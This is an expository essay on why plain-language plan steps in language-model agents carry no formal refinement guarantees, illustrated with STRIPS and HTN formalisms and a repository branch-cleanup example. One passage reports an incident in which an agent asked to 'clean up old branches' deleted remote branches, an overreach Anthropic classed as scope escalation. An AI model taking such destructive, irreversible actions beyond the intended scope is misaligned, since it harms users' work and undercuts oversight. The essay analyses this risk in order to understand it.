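# Why natural-language plan steps in language-model agents carry no refinement guarantees

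## Plan steps in language-model agents and in planning theory

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by issuing a command or calling a tool, reading the result, and choosing the next action until the task is finished. Many agents first write a plan, a short list of steps in ordinary sentences, and wait for a person to approve it before they change anything. In a software project, one step might be "Clean up old branches". After the person approves the plan, the agent decides which commands will carry out that step.

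Automated planning, the older branch of AI that computes sequences of actions in advance, also uses abstract plans that become more detailed in stages. In that field, whoever writes an abstract step also specifies how it relates to concrete actions. The specification may be a description of the step's effects, a fixed list of ways to carry it out, or a defined test that a more detailed plan either passes or fails. Planning researchers can use such specifications to prove, under suitable conditions, that what is true of an abstract plan is also true of some, or of every, concrete plan that carries it out. Such a result is a refinement guarantee. The steps that language models write in ordinary sentences usually have no such specification, and steps without one have no refinement guarantee.

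### How a plan-then-act agent works

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines an agent by a function from its interaction history to its next action. The history contains the agent's calls to its environment and the observations they returned, but not text the model writes for its own use. In *ReAct* (2022), which introduced the common loop of alternating thoughts and actions, a thought likewise does not change the environment or return an observation. A plan is this kind of text, so writing the step "clean up old branches" does not delete any branches.

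Plan-then-act agents split planning from acting. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example from web browsing. Given the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", its planner writes two high-level steps: navigate to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor chooses concrete actions, which are things the agent can do directly, such as a click, a tool call or a shell command. It takes the first step and the HTML of the current page and produces a click on a particular link. It then replaces the old page in its working text with the new one and produces the next action. Erdogan and colleagues intend the plan as a guide that leaves the executor "some flexibility", and their planner can also rewrite the remaining steps after every action.

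The executor receives the plan as part of its input. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), for instance, every call to the executor contains the goal, the current observation, the complete plan, the history so far and the grammar of permitted actions. The call returns a single action, and the model determines how the plan affects that action. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied programming agents whose plan sat in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers supply. They call such a plan "only advisory and without enforcement". At each turn the model reasons from its current context, and the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate there. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own plans and passed these to a generic executor running the *ReAct* loop.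 They report that the executor has the plan as context, but nothing in its control flow enforces the plan's structure.

Commercial coding agents have a person review the plan before the agent acts on it. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan, which the user can edit first. Approval switches the session to a different permission mode. The user can choose to review each edit or, where available, to use auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions. These choices do not depend on what the plan contains. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar read-only mode that produces a strategy for the user to review.

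Armin Ronacher, a programmer who inspected Claude Code's implementation, reported in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) that the plan is a file without "any extra structure beyond text", which the agent reads back when it starts work. The agent is prompted to make the plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively". These requirements are in tension, since a line like "clean up old branches" is quick to scan but gives little of the detail needed to execute it.

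### The vocabulary of planning theory

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment; any fact missing from the set counts as false. An *action* turns one state into another. Its *precondition* lists what must hold before the action can run, and its *effect* lists the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for a robot called Shakey. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, write an action in this format as a triple of precondition, add list and delete list. If the precondition of action $a$ holds in state $s$, then running $a$ gives the new state

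$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A sequence of actions is *executable* if each action's precondition holds when that action is reached. It is a *valid* plan if it also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. A program can check both properties, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used one to check 1,800 runs of language-model systems. They could do this because every task had a hidden formal model behind its plain-language description, and because the systems had to commit to concrete actions.

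Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning adds *compound tasks*, which are steps too abstract for any single action to carry out. In *HDDL*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) treat a compound task as only a name linked to a set of *decomposition methods*, written rules that each replace the task with particular smaller tasks or actions. In their transport example, one method replaces delivering a package with getting to the package, picking it up, getting to the destination and dropping it. A *refinement* is a more concrete plan that carries out an abstract one, so these four steps refine "deliver". The planner keeps refining until only actions remain.

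*Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2020) compares the rules for decomposing tasks, called methods, with the rules of a formal grammar, which fix what counts as a sentence. In *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), a paper on the field's international planning competition, an executable sequence likewise counts as a solution only if the planner can obtain it from the initial task by applying methods. A sequence that delivers the package is therefore not a solution if the methods cannot produce it.

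A high-level step in an agent's plan resembles a compound task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agents, holds that STRIPS and HTN planning "map naturally to the plan structures of LLM agents". This seems right about structure, since in both cases a large step breaks up into smaller ones. But a natural-language step lacks the written methods that come with a compound task, and a language model can't be relied on to supply the missing formal part. The same survey reports that when models translated tasks into PDDL, the standard input language for planners, their output was usually correct in syntax, but on one benchmark, Planetarium, only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning.

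### A repository with three branches

For example, a software repository has three branches, A, B and C, each a separate line of work on the same project. Each branch has a local copy on the developer's machine and a remote copy on a shared server. The team has merged A and B into the main version of the project, but not C. The agent has six actions, each deleting one copy of one branch, and its approved plan is the single line "clean up old branches".

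The initial state contains eight facts:

$$s_0 = \{\textit{local}(A), \textit{local}(B), \textit{local}(C), \textit{remote}(A), \textit{remote}(B), \textit{remote}(C), \textit{merged}(A), \textit{merged}(B)\}$$

The action that deletes the remote copy of A looks like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\textit{delete-remote}(A)\\
&\quad \mathrm{pre} = \{\textit{remote}(A)\}\\
&\quad \mathrm{add} = \varnothing\\
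&\quad \mathrm{del} = \{\textit{remote}(A)\}
\end{aligned}$$

Running $\textit{delete-remote}(A)$ in $s_0$ removes the fact $\textit{remote}(A)$ and leaves the other seven facts unchanged. The agent cannot run it twice, because the precondition no longer holds afterward. The other five actions have the same form. The precondition does not require the branch to be merged, so $\textit{delete-remote}(C)$ is just as executable. A stricter tool might block the deletion of unmerged branches, but that limit would come from the tool and would apply under any plan.

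The agent could carry out the line in several ways. It could delete only the local copies of A and B, or it could delete the remote copies as well, for four deletions in all. If C is the branch that has gone untouched the longest, an agent that takes "old" to mean inactive rather than merged would start with C, and deleting both of its copies could lose work that exists nowhere else. All of these sequences are executable from $s_0$, and they end in different states. The action definitions give the exact consequences of each sequence, but they don't determine which one the plan calls for.

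The wording comes from a real case, where it was a user's request rather than a plan step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts the example from an internal incident log at Anthropic. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern match and issued a delete. Anthropic classes this as scope escalation because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

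### The argument

The case against refinement guarantees for steps like this one runs as follows.

1. Planning theory has three ways to settle which sequences of concrete actions carry out an abstract step: an effect description, which states what is true after the step and under what starting conditions; a fixed set of decomposition methods; and a checked refinement relation, a defined test of whether a concrete sequence is a refinement of the step.
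2. "Clean up old branches" has no effect description. Nobody has written down which copies must be gone afterwards or which must remain.
3. It has no fixed decomposition methods. The executor composes the actions at run time from what it observes.
4. It has no checked refinement relation. No part of the agent compares the actions with the step by a defined test.
5. So nothing in the plan settles which action sequences carry out the step.
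6. A refinement guarantee is a proved statement about some or all refinements of a plan. Where nothing settles which sequences are refinements, there is nothing definite for the proof to be about.

Language-model agents commonly write their plans in ordinary language. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares such plans with plans in PDDL, where each step has an explicit precondition and effect, and observes that natural language provides "no mechanism to enforce plan structure". *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) grants that plain task descriptions adapt well to circumstances, but says that they lack "the formal guarantees required for robust and reliable automation".

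Developers can add structure to a plan, but different kinds constrain different things. Srivastava and colleagues introduce a few reserved keywords, including FORALL, because they found that models told to do something for all items in a set mostly did it for only some of them. Writing the example step with FORALL would make the agent visit every branch on a list, but a language model would still draw up that list and have to decide which branches count as "old". Oota and colleagues built executors that dispatch the steps of a plan in the declared order, but the model still chooses which actions complete each step. An agent could therefore run every step in sequence and still delete the remote copies.

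The premise most open to dispute is that there are only three ways to settle the matter, since the ordinary meaning of the words already rules out many actions. Nobody who knows English and a little about software would count sending an e-mail as cleaning up old branches. The plan therefore does constrain the agent, and the conclusion is only that it does not settle every case. Competent readers may well disagree, for example, about whether the step covers the remote copies. Whoever decides such cases, whether the user, the executor or a second model acting as judge, has to rely on something that is not in the plan.

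The argument also applies more strongly to some steps than to others. "Delete the local copies of A and B, and nothing else" leaves open only the order of the two deletions. In *Plan-and-Patch*, the plan already names the actions and their arguments, and the executor follows them in order, so refinement has little left to add. The argument applies mainly to steps that several different action sequences could plausibly carry out. Such steps also tend to make a plan shorter than a list of commands, and so worth a reviewer's time.

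The lack of refinement guarantees does not mean that an agent will misbehave. An executor that reads "clean up old branches" may check which branches the team has merged, delete two local copies and ask about the rest. How often agents depart from the steps they declare is an empirical question, which Oota and colleagues have measured, and the numbered premises would hold even if they never did. A full specification would not make an agent obey either, but it would let an observer establish from the plan alone that the agent had disobeyed. In Anthropic's incident, nobody could establish this from the wording, and the company instead based its verdict on what the user had probably meant and how much damage the action could do.

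A plan can be good even if its steps carry no refinement guarantees. Deleting stale branches may be exactly what the project needs, and a loosely worded step may be the best anyone can write at the time. When Erdogan and colleagues' planner first wrote "identify the top contributor and follow them", it could not name the contributor because the agent had not yet opened the page that listed contributors. The planner could add the name to the remaining plan only after the executor had clicked through to that page. Similarly, if neither the user nor the agent has checked which of the repository's branches the team has merged, writing a more specific step would require guessing.

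## What a step promises to change and to leave alone

An effect description has to cover both what a step will change and what it will leave alone. For a single action, such as deleting the remote copy of branch A, the add and delete lists specify both. A high-level step is harder to describe because an agent can carry it out in several ways. Some changes happen whichever way the agent chooses, while others depend on the choice.

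### Guaranteed and possible effects

*Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021) makes this distinction exact for compound tasks whose subtasks come in a fixed order. Let $F$ be the set of all facts and $c$ a compound task. $E(c)$ is the set of states from which at least one sequence of actions that refines $c$ is executable. For a state $s$ in $E(c)$, $R_s(c)$ is the set of states in which the task can end if it starts in $s$.

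A fact is a positive postcondition of $c$ in $s$ if it is true in every state in $R_s(c)$, and a negative postcondition if it is false in every one of them:

$$\mathrm{post}^+_s(c) = \bigcap_{s' \in R_s(c)} s' \qquad\qquad \mathrm{post}^-_s(c) = F \setminus \bigcup_{s' \in R_s(c)} s'$$

A fact may be true after a task only because it was true before. For the guaranteed positive effects, Olz and colleagues therefore take the postconditions that all starting states share and remove any fact that was true in every starting state anyway:

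$$\mathrm{eff}^+_*(c) = \Big(\bigcap_{s \in E(c)} \mathrm{post}^+_s(c)\Big) \setminus \bigcap_{s \in E(c)} s \qquad\qquad \mathrm{eff}^-_*(c) = \bigcap_{s \in E(c)} \mathrm{post}^-_s(c)$$

The negative effects need no such subtraction. Preconditions in this formalism only require facts to be true, so adding a fact to a starting state never makes the task impossible. Every fact therefore holds in at least one starting state from which the task can be carried out.

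Possible effects use unions where guaranteed effects use intersections. It is enough that one run of the task, from one starting state, makes the fact true or makes it false:

$$\text{poss-eff}^+_*(c) = \bigcup_{s \in E(c)}\ \bigcup_{s' \in R_s(c)} (s' \setminus s) \qquad\qquad \text{poss-eff}^-_*(c) = \bigcup_{s \in E(c)}\ \bigcup_{s' \in R_s(c)} (s \setminus s')$$

The paper's running example is a truck that moves between three places, A, B and C. The action $\textit{drive}(x,y)$ requires $\textit{at}(x)$, adds $\textit{at}(y)$ and deletes $\textit{at}(x)$. The compound task $\textit{get-to}(C)$ has four methods. The truck can drive to C directly from A or B, or it can first get to A or B by any route and then drive to C. Every refinement ends with a drive into C, so $\textit{at}(C)$ is a guaranteed effect.

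Leaving A is a possible but not guaranteed effect, because $E(c)$ contains the state $\{\textit{at}(A), \textit{at}(B)\}$, in which the truck is in two places at once. Nothing in the formalism forbids this. If the truck drives from B to C in that state, it ends in $\{\textit{at}(A), \textit{at}(C)\}$ and is still at A. If it starts in $\{\textit{at}(A)\}$, it always ends in $\{\textit{at}(C)\}$ and so always leaves A. Olz and colleagues mention that one could drop such impossible states from $E(c)$. If only the three states with the truck in a single place remain, the task always ends with the truck at C and nowhere else. A task's guarantees therefore depend on which starting states count, as well as on the ways of carrying it out.

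*Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (De Silva, Sardina and Padgham, 2017) defines a similar notion for agent programs in which a programmer supplies a library of plans for each goal. A *must literal* of a goal is a fact, or the negation of a fact, that holds at the end of every successful execution. It is closer to a postcondition than to an effect, since it may have held all along. In the paper's example, a Mars rover has to transmit soil results to its lander. It can open a connection, send the results and close the connection, or, if the lander is out of range, it can drive there and upload them. The lander gets the results either way, so "results transmitted" is a must literal, but being at the lander is not. Someone who approved the step "transmit the results" could count on the transmission, but would have to allow for the rover driving to the lander.

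### The frame assumption

A list of what a step changes is of little use to a reviewer unless everything else stays the same, and the list alone does not logically imply that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new color, and moving it gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its color.

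John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this as the frame problem in 1969. The obvious repair is to write a rule, called a frame axiom, for each property that each action leaves alone. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this takes almost $M \times N$ axioms. The small repository with three branches has six deletions and nine possible facts (local copy, remote copy and merged, for each branch). Each deletion leaves eight facts alone, so even this repository would need 48 axioms.

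The frame assumption is the general rule that whatever a description does not mention stays unchanged. The STRIPS formula for running an action already includes this rule. If a description mentions only the loss of the local copies of A and B, the frame assumption reduces the possible outcomes for the other four copies from sixteen to one.

The rule is only as reliable as the list of facts it applies to. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too, even if the description mentions only the cup. Similarly, a repository's server might close any open request to merge a branch once the branch's remote copy is gone. The model with nine facts doesn't include open requests, so a plan could be correct in the model and still close one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the point further by inventing a property: every particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge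 is on. Switching the fridge off then changes a fact about every particle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that inertia is justified only with the right choice of objects and predicates. In formal planning, a person makes that choice in advance, and anyone can inspect it.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) recognized in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* that programmers face the same problem when they specify what a procedure should do. A specification usually states the changes the caller wants and leaves out what should stay the same. Programmers may not need to write out the rest by hand, since Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, describes a method that uses a procedure's ordinary postconditions to infer what it may change. The method requires a formal postcondition, in which it is clear which properties appear. An English step doesn't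 provide one, so the method doesn't show that an agent's plan can omit an explicit "and nothing else".

### A description for the branch step

Here is one effect description for "clean up old branches". Its delete list depends on the state $s$ in which the step starts:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\textit{clean-up-branches}\\
&\quad \mathrm{pre} = \varnothing\\
&\quad \mathrm{add} = \varnothing\\
&\quad \mathrm{del} = \{\textit{local}(b) : \textit{merged}(b) \in s\}
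\end{aligned}$$

In the repository's initial state $s_0$, where the team has merged A and B, the delete list comes to $\textit{local}(A)$ and $\textit{local}(B)$. By the frame assumption, the step must end in

$$\{\textit{local}(C), \textit{remote}(A), \textit{remote}(B), \textit{remote}(C), \textit{merged}(A), \textit{merged}(B)\}.$$

A program can compare this set with the state of the repository afterward. If $\textit{remote}(A)$ is missing, the agent did not do what the description required, whatever its reasons.

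Writing the description required several decisions that the English sentence leaves open. In the description, "old" means merged rather than inactive, which would require dates that this model does not contain. "Clean up" means delete rather than archive, and "branches" means local copies only. The description also applies to every merged branch, including any that a colleague may still be using. Because the precondition is empty, the agent may start without checking that its record of merged branches is up to date or that a backup exists.

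English does have a frame assumption. A person who hears "clean up old branches" will assume that new branches should stay, and would be astonished to find the project's documentation gone too. Users can also make the assumption explicit by adding "and change nothing else". This protects the documentation but does not settle what happens to C or to the remote copies. The frame assumption covers only what a description does not mention, and whether "old branches" includes C depends on how one interprets "old".

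### Compound tasks have no stated effects either

Compound tasks in standard HTN planning, like the English step, have no effect description, so this comparison may look unfair. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses a definition in which a method has a name, a task to which it applies, preconditions and a sequence of subtasks. The definition includes no effects for either the method or the task. HDDL, the language of the international planning competitions, does not give compound tasks effects either. If planning researchers can work with steps that are little more than names, the missing effect description cannot be what sets "clean up old branches" apart.

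A program can work out a compound task's effects from its methods, though the objection is right about what planners write down. The methods determine which action sequences are refinements. Those refinements and the effects of their actions determine $E(c)$, $R_s(c)$ and everything the definitions build on them.

Suppose the repository had a compound task with two methods, one that deletes the local copies of A and B and one that also deletes their remote copies. From $s_0$, the task is guaranteed to remove the two local copies and may also remove the two remote ones. Neither copy of C can disappear. A reviewer could learn all this from the methods, even if nobody had written any effects for the task. If a third method deleted both copies of C, no deletion would be common to all three methods, so the task would no longer guarantee any. All six deletions would be possible effects, although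 no single run would make all six. Olz and colleagues point out that guaranteed effects all hold together after the task, while two possible effects may never hold in the same state.

One can test whether a fact $f$ is a possible positive effect of $c$ by solving a planning problem in which every fact except $f$ is true at the start, $c$ is the only task, and $f$ is the goal. If a plan exists, $f$ is a possible effect. Let $\textit{not-f}$ be an extra fact that is true whenever $f$ is false. To show that $f$ is guaranteed, the planner must also establish that no refinement of $c$ ends with $\textit{not-f}$ true, whether or not $f$ held at the start.

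Working out one effect is therefore as hard as planning itself. If the methods contain no recursion, or recursion only through the last subtask, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. With unrestricted recursion it is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. Both results assume that each method fixes the order of its subtasks. If methods can leave that order open and recursion is unrestricted, even whether a plan exists is undecidable.

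Olz and colleagues also give a relaxed version that ignores the preconditions of all actions. Every refinement then counts as executable, and the last action that affects $f$ decides whether $f$ is true at the end. A program can find these last actions in polynomial time. Because the relaxation includes refinements that could never run, it may list a possible effect that cannot occur or miss a guaranteed one. Both errors are on the cautious side. If the task can be executed at all, any fact the relaxed version lists as guaranteed holds after every executable refinement.

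The algorithm of de Silva and colleagues makes the same tradeoff. It runs in polynomial time on libraries without recursion and never reports a false must literal, but it misses some true ones. In one of their examples, the plan for going to work on Fridays includes having drinks. The plan for driving home requires a sober driver, so it does not apply, and the agent always ends the day without its car. The algorithm fails to list the missing car as a must literal because it does not check whether drinking conflicts with the condition for driving.

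In *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on 26 domains from the 2020 and 2023 planning competitions and found exact inference "hardly feasible". Although they used only the first and usually smallest problem in nearly every domain and allowed 15 days for each, they got no exact results for two domains and incomplete results for several others. Much of the time went into unsolvable problems, which most planners are not designed to recognize.

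The relaxed version did surprisingly well in the domains where the two could be compared. It found all of the preconditions and all of the guaranteed negative effects of compound tasks, but only 63.67% of the guaranteed positive effects. For a task that consists of deletions, missing positive effects matters less than missing negative ones would. A planner that used relaxed preconditions and effects to discard hopeless plans early won every track for totally ordered problems at the 2023 competition.

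In the same evaluation, formal tasks guaranteed few changes. In the transport domain, a compound task had 3.6 possible negative effects on average, of which 0.4 were guaranteed. In a domain about connecting home entertainment equipment, the averages were 11.79 and zero. A compound task with written methods can therefore guarantee about as little change as "clean up old branches" does. But its possible effects are still limited, and a reviewer can find out which changes it rules out.

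The English step has no methods from which to compute $R_s(c)$. An analyst could start from the agent's six actions instead and conclude that the step may delete any of the six copies. But "update the documentation" would have the same limit, so the limit gives a reviewer no reason to approve one step and reject the other.

### Descriptions written by a model

A language model might write the description instead of the user or a programmer. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates a plain-language plan into a Kripke structure, a formal model of states and the moves between them. Each action gets preconditions and effects, and the plan's goal becomes a formula in temporal logic. The model-checking program NuSMV then tests whether the formula holds.

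The model checker can verify the formal plan but not the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports low accuracy on the Planetarium benchmark, which is one reason for caution, though the benchmark is old and newer models may well do better. The main difficulty with the branch step would remain even if the translation were flawless, because the translator would still have to get the meaning of "old" from the conversation or the user.

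RunAgent, in which Srivastava and colleagues added reserved keywords to plain-language plans, has models write and check constraints on the work. Before execution begins, a model derives these constraints from the task and the specific case, not from the plan's steps. It lists the conditions that any correct solution must meet, one per item. Its prompt calls for both explicit requirements and implicit assumptions that the case needs. For a request to schedule a meeting, the list might contain the meeting's length, the working hours and the times when each participant is busy. The constraints therefore limit the solution as a whole and do not describe what any one step will change.

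After each step, RunAgent has a model decide whether the step's output narrows down the solution. If it does, a model picks out the relevant constraints, another call explains whether the output violates each of them, and a further call turns the explanation into a yes or no. If the output violates a constraint, RunAgent retries the step with the reason attached. If it runs out of attempts, a fallback model carries out the step and RunAgent continues without checking it further.

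On 1,000 calendar problems, RunAgent produced the reference answer 81.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% when Srivastava and colleagues switched off constraint checking. They used GPT-4o for every component, and GPT-4o scored 46.9% when it carried out the same plans without RunAgent. On trip planning, RunAgent scored only 14.73%, about twice GPT-4o's 6.69% with the same plans. A competing method, PlanGEN, reached 41.63% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the choice of model probably explains much of that gap, since Gemini alone scored 34.75%. GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve in the same system.

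The 5.7-point gain on calendar problems is decent evidence that model-written constraints help on average, but it does not show that any particular list is correct or complete. RunAgent cannot check this independently, because the same model writes the constraints, selects the relevant ones and, prompted to "apply human intuition and common sense", judges whether the output meets them. Users can also supply their own constraints and clarifying facts, such as that a person whose meeting ends at noon is free at noon, and RunAgent can rely on a human's word for those.

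Timing would be a further problem for the branch step, because RunAgent checks the output after the step is complete. This works for a calendar, where the system can propose another time, but much less well for deleting a remote branch, since a second attempt does not restore the branch.

In *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025), people write the preconditions and effects of every compound task, and ChatGPT proposes a way to carry out a task only when no written method leads to a plan. Suppose the task is to fly a package from one airport to another, with the effect that the package is at the second airport. ChatGPT suggests a sequence of actions, and the planner simulates it and then reaches a *verifier task*, which changes nothing and has the compound task's effects as its preconditions. If the package is not at the second airport in the simulated state, the verifier task cannot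 run and the planner rejects the suggestion before anything happens in the world.

Because of these verifier tasks, every plan that ChatHTN returns achieves the stated effects of its tasks, however poor ChatGPT's suggestions were. This is a refinement guarantee for steps that a language model helped to fill in, as long as the actions behave as described. The researchers had not expected to need so many checks. Their handwritten methods were reliable on their own, but plans that combined them with ChatGPT's suggestions sometimes failed to achieve a task, so the researchers put a verifier after every decomposition. The guarantee does not ensure that ChatHTN will find a plan. It sometimes found none for a solvable problem, so in the tests it got five attempts at each.

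The guarantee also covers only the listed effects. A verifier task tests whether those effects hold, not whether everything else stayed the same. If the stated effect of the branch task is that the local copies of A and B are gone, a suggestion that deletes all six copies passes. To block it, a person would have to add that the other four copies must still exist, which means deciding something that "clean up old branches" doesn't specify.

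## Which action sequences may carry out a step

A decomposition method replaces a compound task with smaller tasks or actions, much as a grammar rule replaces "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase". In *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, Lin, Behnke and colleagues spell out the correspondence for totally ordered problems, in which every method fixes the order of its subtasks. Actions correspond to words, compound tasks to grammatical categories, and methods to grammar rules. A set of methods therefore determines which action sequences carry out a task, just as a grammar determines which strings of words are sentences.

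### Two methods for cleaning up branches

In the definition that Lin and colleagues use, a method is a triple

$$m = (\mathrm{prec}(m),\ c,\ \langle t_1, \dots, t_n \rangle).$$

Here $\mathrm{prec}(m)$ is the set of facts the method requires, $c$ is the compound task it replaces, and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tasks or actions that take its place. Applying the method leaves everything before and after $c$ where it was:

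$$\langle u,\ c,\ v \rangle \ \to_m\ \langle u,\ t_1, \dots, t_n,\ v \rangle$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are any sequences, including empty ones. As before, a solution must be executable, and the methods must be able to produce it from the initial tasks. Each method's precondition must also hold just before the first action that the method contributed.

Written out in this form, the two methods that the previous section imagined for the repository are:

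$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 = (&\{\textit{merged}(A), \textit{merged}(B)\},\ \textit{clean-up},\\
&\langle \textit{delete-local}(A), \textit{delete-local}(B) \rangle)\\[4pt]
m_2 = (&\{\textit{merged}(A), \textit{merged}(B)\},\ \textit{clean-up},\\
&\langle \textit{delete-local}(A), \textit{delete-local}(B), \textit{delete-remote}(A), \textit{delete-remote}(B) \rangle)
\end{aligned}$$

Both preconditions hold in the initial state $s_0$, and neither method introduces another compound task, so rewriting stops after one step. The task $\textit{clean-up}$ has exactly two refinements, one with two deletions and one with four.

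Deleting the local copy of B before the local copy of A is not a refinement, although it leaves the repository in the same state as $m_1$. The four deletions in $m_2$ have 24 possible orders, all with the same result, but the method permits only one. An author who does not care about the order can leave it unspecified, and $m_2$ would then permit all 24.

This strictness matters when the route to a result carries its own risks. Suppose the agent could also restore a branch from a backup. It could then delete both copies of C, restore them, and delete the local copies of A and B. The final state would be the one that $m_1$ produces, but for a while C would have existed only in the backup. Neither method permits this sequence. Höller and colleagues, who designed the planning language HDDL, stress that HTN planning is not about reaching a goal state, and that a problem may have no goal formula.

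A definite set of refinements need not be a small one. In the HDDL transport example, one method for getting to a place is to get to some intermediate place and then drive on. A planner can apply it again and again, so it permits routes of any length. Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, prove that methods without recursion always give a finite set of sequences, and that totally ordered methods give exactly the context-free languages, a standard class in the theory of formal grammars. Their proofs, which leave out method preconditions, split the set of solutions in two:

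$$L = L_{\text{methods}} \cap L_{\text{executable}}$$

The first set contains every sequence the methods could produce if actions had no preconditions. The second contains every sequence executable from the initial state. For the English step "clean up old branches", the agent's six actions still determine the second set, but nothing determines the first.

The same paper covers task insertion, a looser rule that lets a planner add actions that no method introduced. With task insertion, deleting the local copies of A and B and then both copies of C would count as carrying out $\textit{clean-up}$, since the two deletions in $m_1$ occur in the right order. The methods then specify what the agent must do but don't limit what else it does. A reviewer who wants to rule out the loss of C therefore needs to know both which methods are on the list and that the list is exhaustive.

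### Checking a sequence against the methods

Because totally ordered methods behave like a grammar, a program can check a sequence by parsing it. Lin and colleagues adapt a standard parsing algorithm, CYK, which works upward from the actions. For a sequence of $n$ actions, it fills a table in which the entry $T[i,j]$ lists every task that the methods can turn into the stretch from action $i$ to action $j$. If each method has two subtasks, the rule for longer stretches is

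$$T[i,j] = \{\, c : c \to \langle x, y \rangle,\ x \in T[i,k],\ y \in T[k+1,j],\ i \le k < j \,\}.$$

The program first splits longer methods into pairs by introducing helper tasks, and it checks each method's precondition as it fills the table. The sequence refines the initial task if that task appears in $T[1,n]$. When the two local deletions are in the order A, B, method $m_1$ joins the neighboring entries and puts $\textit{clean-up}$ in $T[1,2]$. When the order is B, A, no method joins them, so $T[1,2]$ stays empty and the check fails.

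Checking whether a given sequence of actions carries out a step takes polynomial time if every method fixes the order of its subtasks. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that the check is NP-complete if methods can leave that order open, so it then has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP. This result holds even if no action has preconditions or effects, no method is recursive, and decomposition goes only two levels deep.

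Checking a sequence is hard because it does not show which task each action came from. If several tasks run side by side, their actions can interleave, and the program has to find an assignment of actions to tasks that fits the methods. The proof uses this to encode vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, which asks whether some $k$ nodes of a network touch all of its edges. Each edge becomes a compound task with two methods, one for each end, so decomposing the task selects one of the edge's two nodes. Other tasks use up the actions that belong to the unselected nodes. The methods can produce a certain sequence exactly when the network has a cover of size $k$, so a fast way to check sequences would also be a fast way to solve vertex cover.

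These results apply to problems in which every task and action names particular objects. Planners' input files usually contain variables instead, so a single method covers every truck or branch. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) shows that checking a sequence directly against such a file is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if no method is empty. Fixing the order of the subtasks does not make either problem easier.

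A check like this may be too slow to run on a large plan, but it still has a correct answer. Some classes of problem are easy to check, researchers have built several verifiers, and a verifier has much less to search for when the planner records the methods it applied. If a step has no methods or any other specification, a verifier has no correct answer to find, however much computing power a reviewer has.

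### When a step has neither methods nor effects

When an executor reaches "clean up old branches", it creates a decomposition based on what it finds in the repository. It may produce one of the two sequences above, but there is no list to check its sequence against. Running the executor many times and collecting the results would not produce a stable list. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that ChatGPT rarely gave the same output twice for the same input, and the problem persisted when they set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

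Defining the permitted sequences as all those the model could produce from the prompt would give no way to tell when an executor had gone wrong. A model that samples its output usually gives at least a tiny probability to almost any continuation, so the set would exclude almost nothing. If the output were fully deterministic, the set would contain only the sequence the executor produced, so whatever it did would count as correct.

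Either methods or an effect description would be enough to determine which action sequences may carry out a step. If a step has methods, a program can parse the agent's sequence against them and can also compute the step's effects. If the step has only an effect description, a program can simulate the sequence from $s_0$ and compare the final state with the one the description requires. The table applies both tests to four sequences, using the effect description from the previous section, which requires that the local copies of merged branches be deleted and everything else be left unchanged.

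| Sequence from $s_0$ | Do the two methods permit it? | Does it satisfy the effect description? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete local A, local B | Yes | Yes |
| Delete local B, local A | No | Yes |
| Delete local A, local B, remote A, remote B | Yes | No |
| Delete local C, remote C | No | No |

The two tests give different results for the second and third sequences because the methods and the effect description reflect different decisions about order and remote copies. Either test alone can still determine whether each sequence carries out "clean up old branches". The argument against a refinement guarantee therefore has to show that the step has neither methods nor an effect description.

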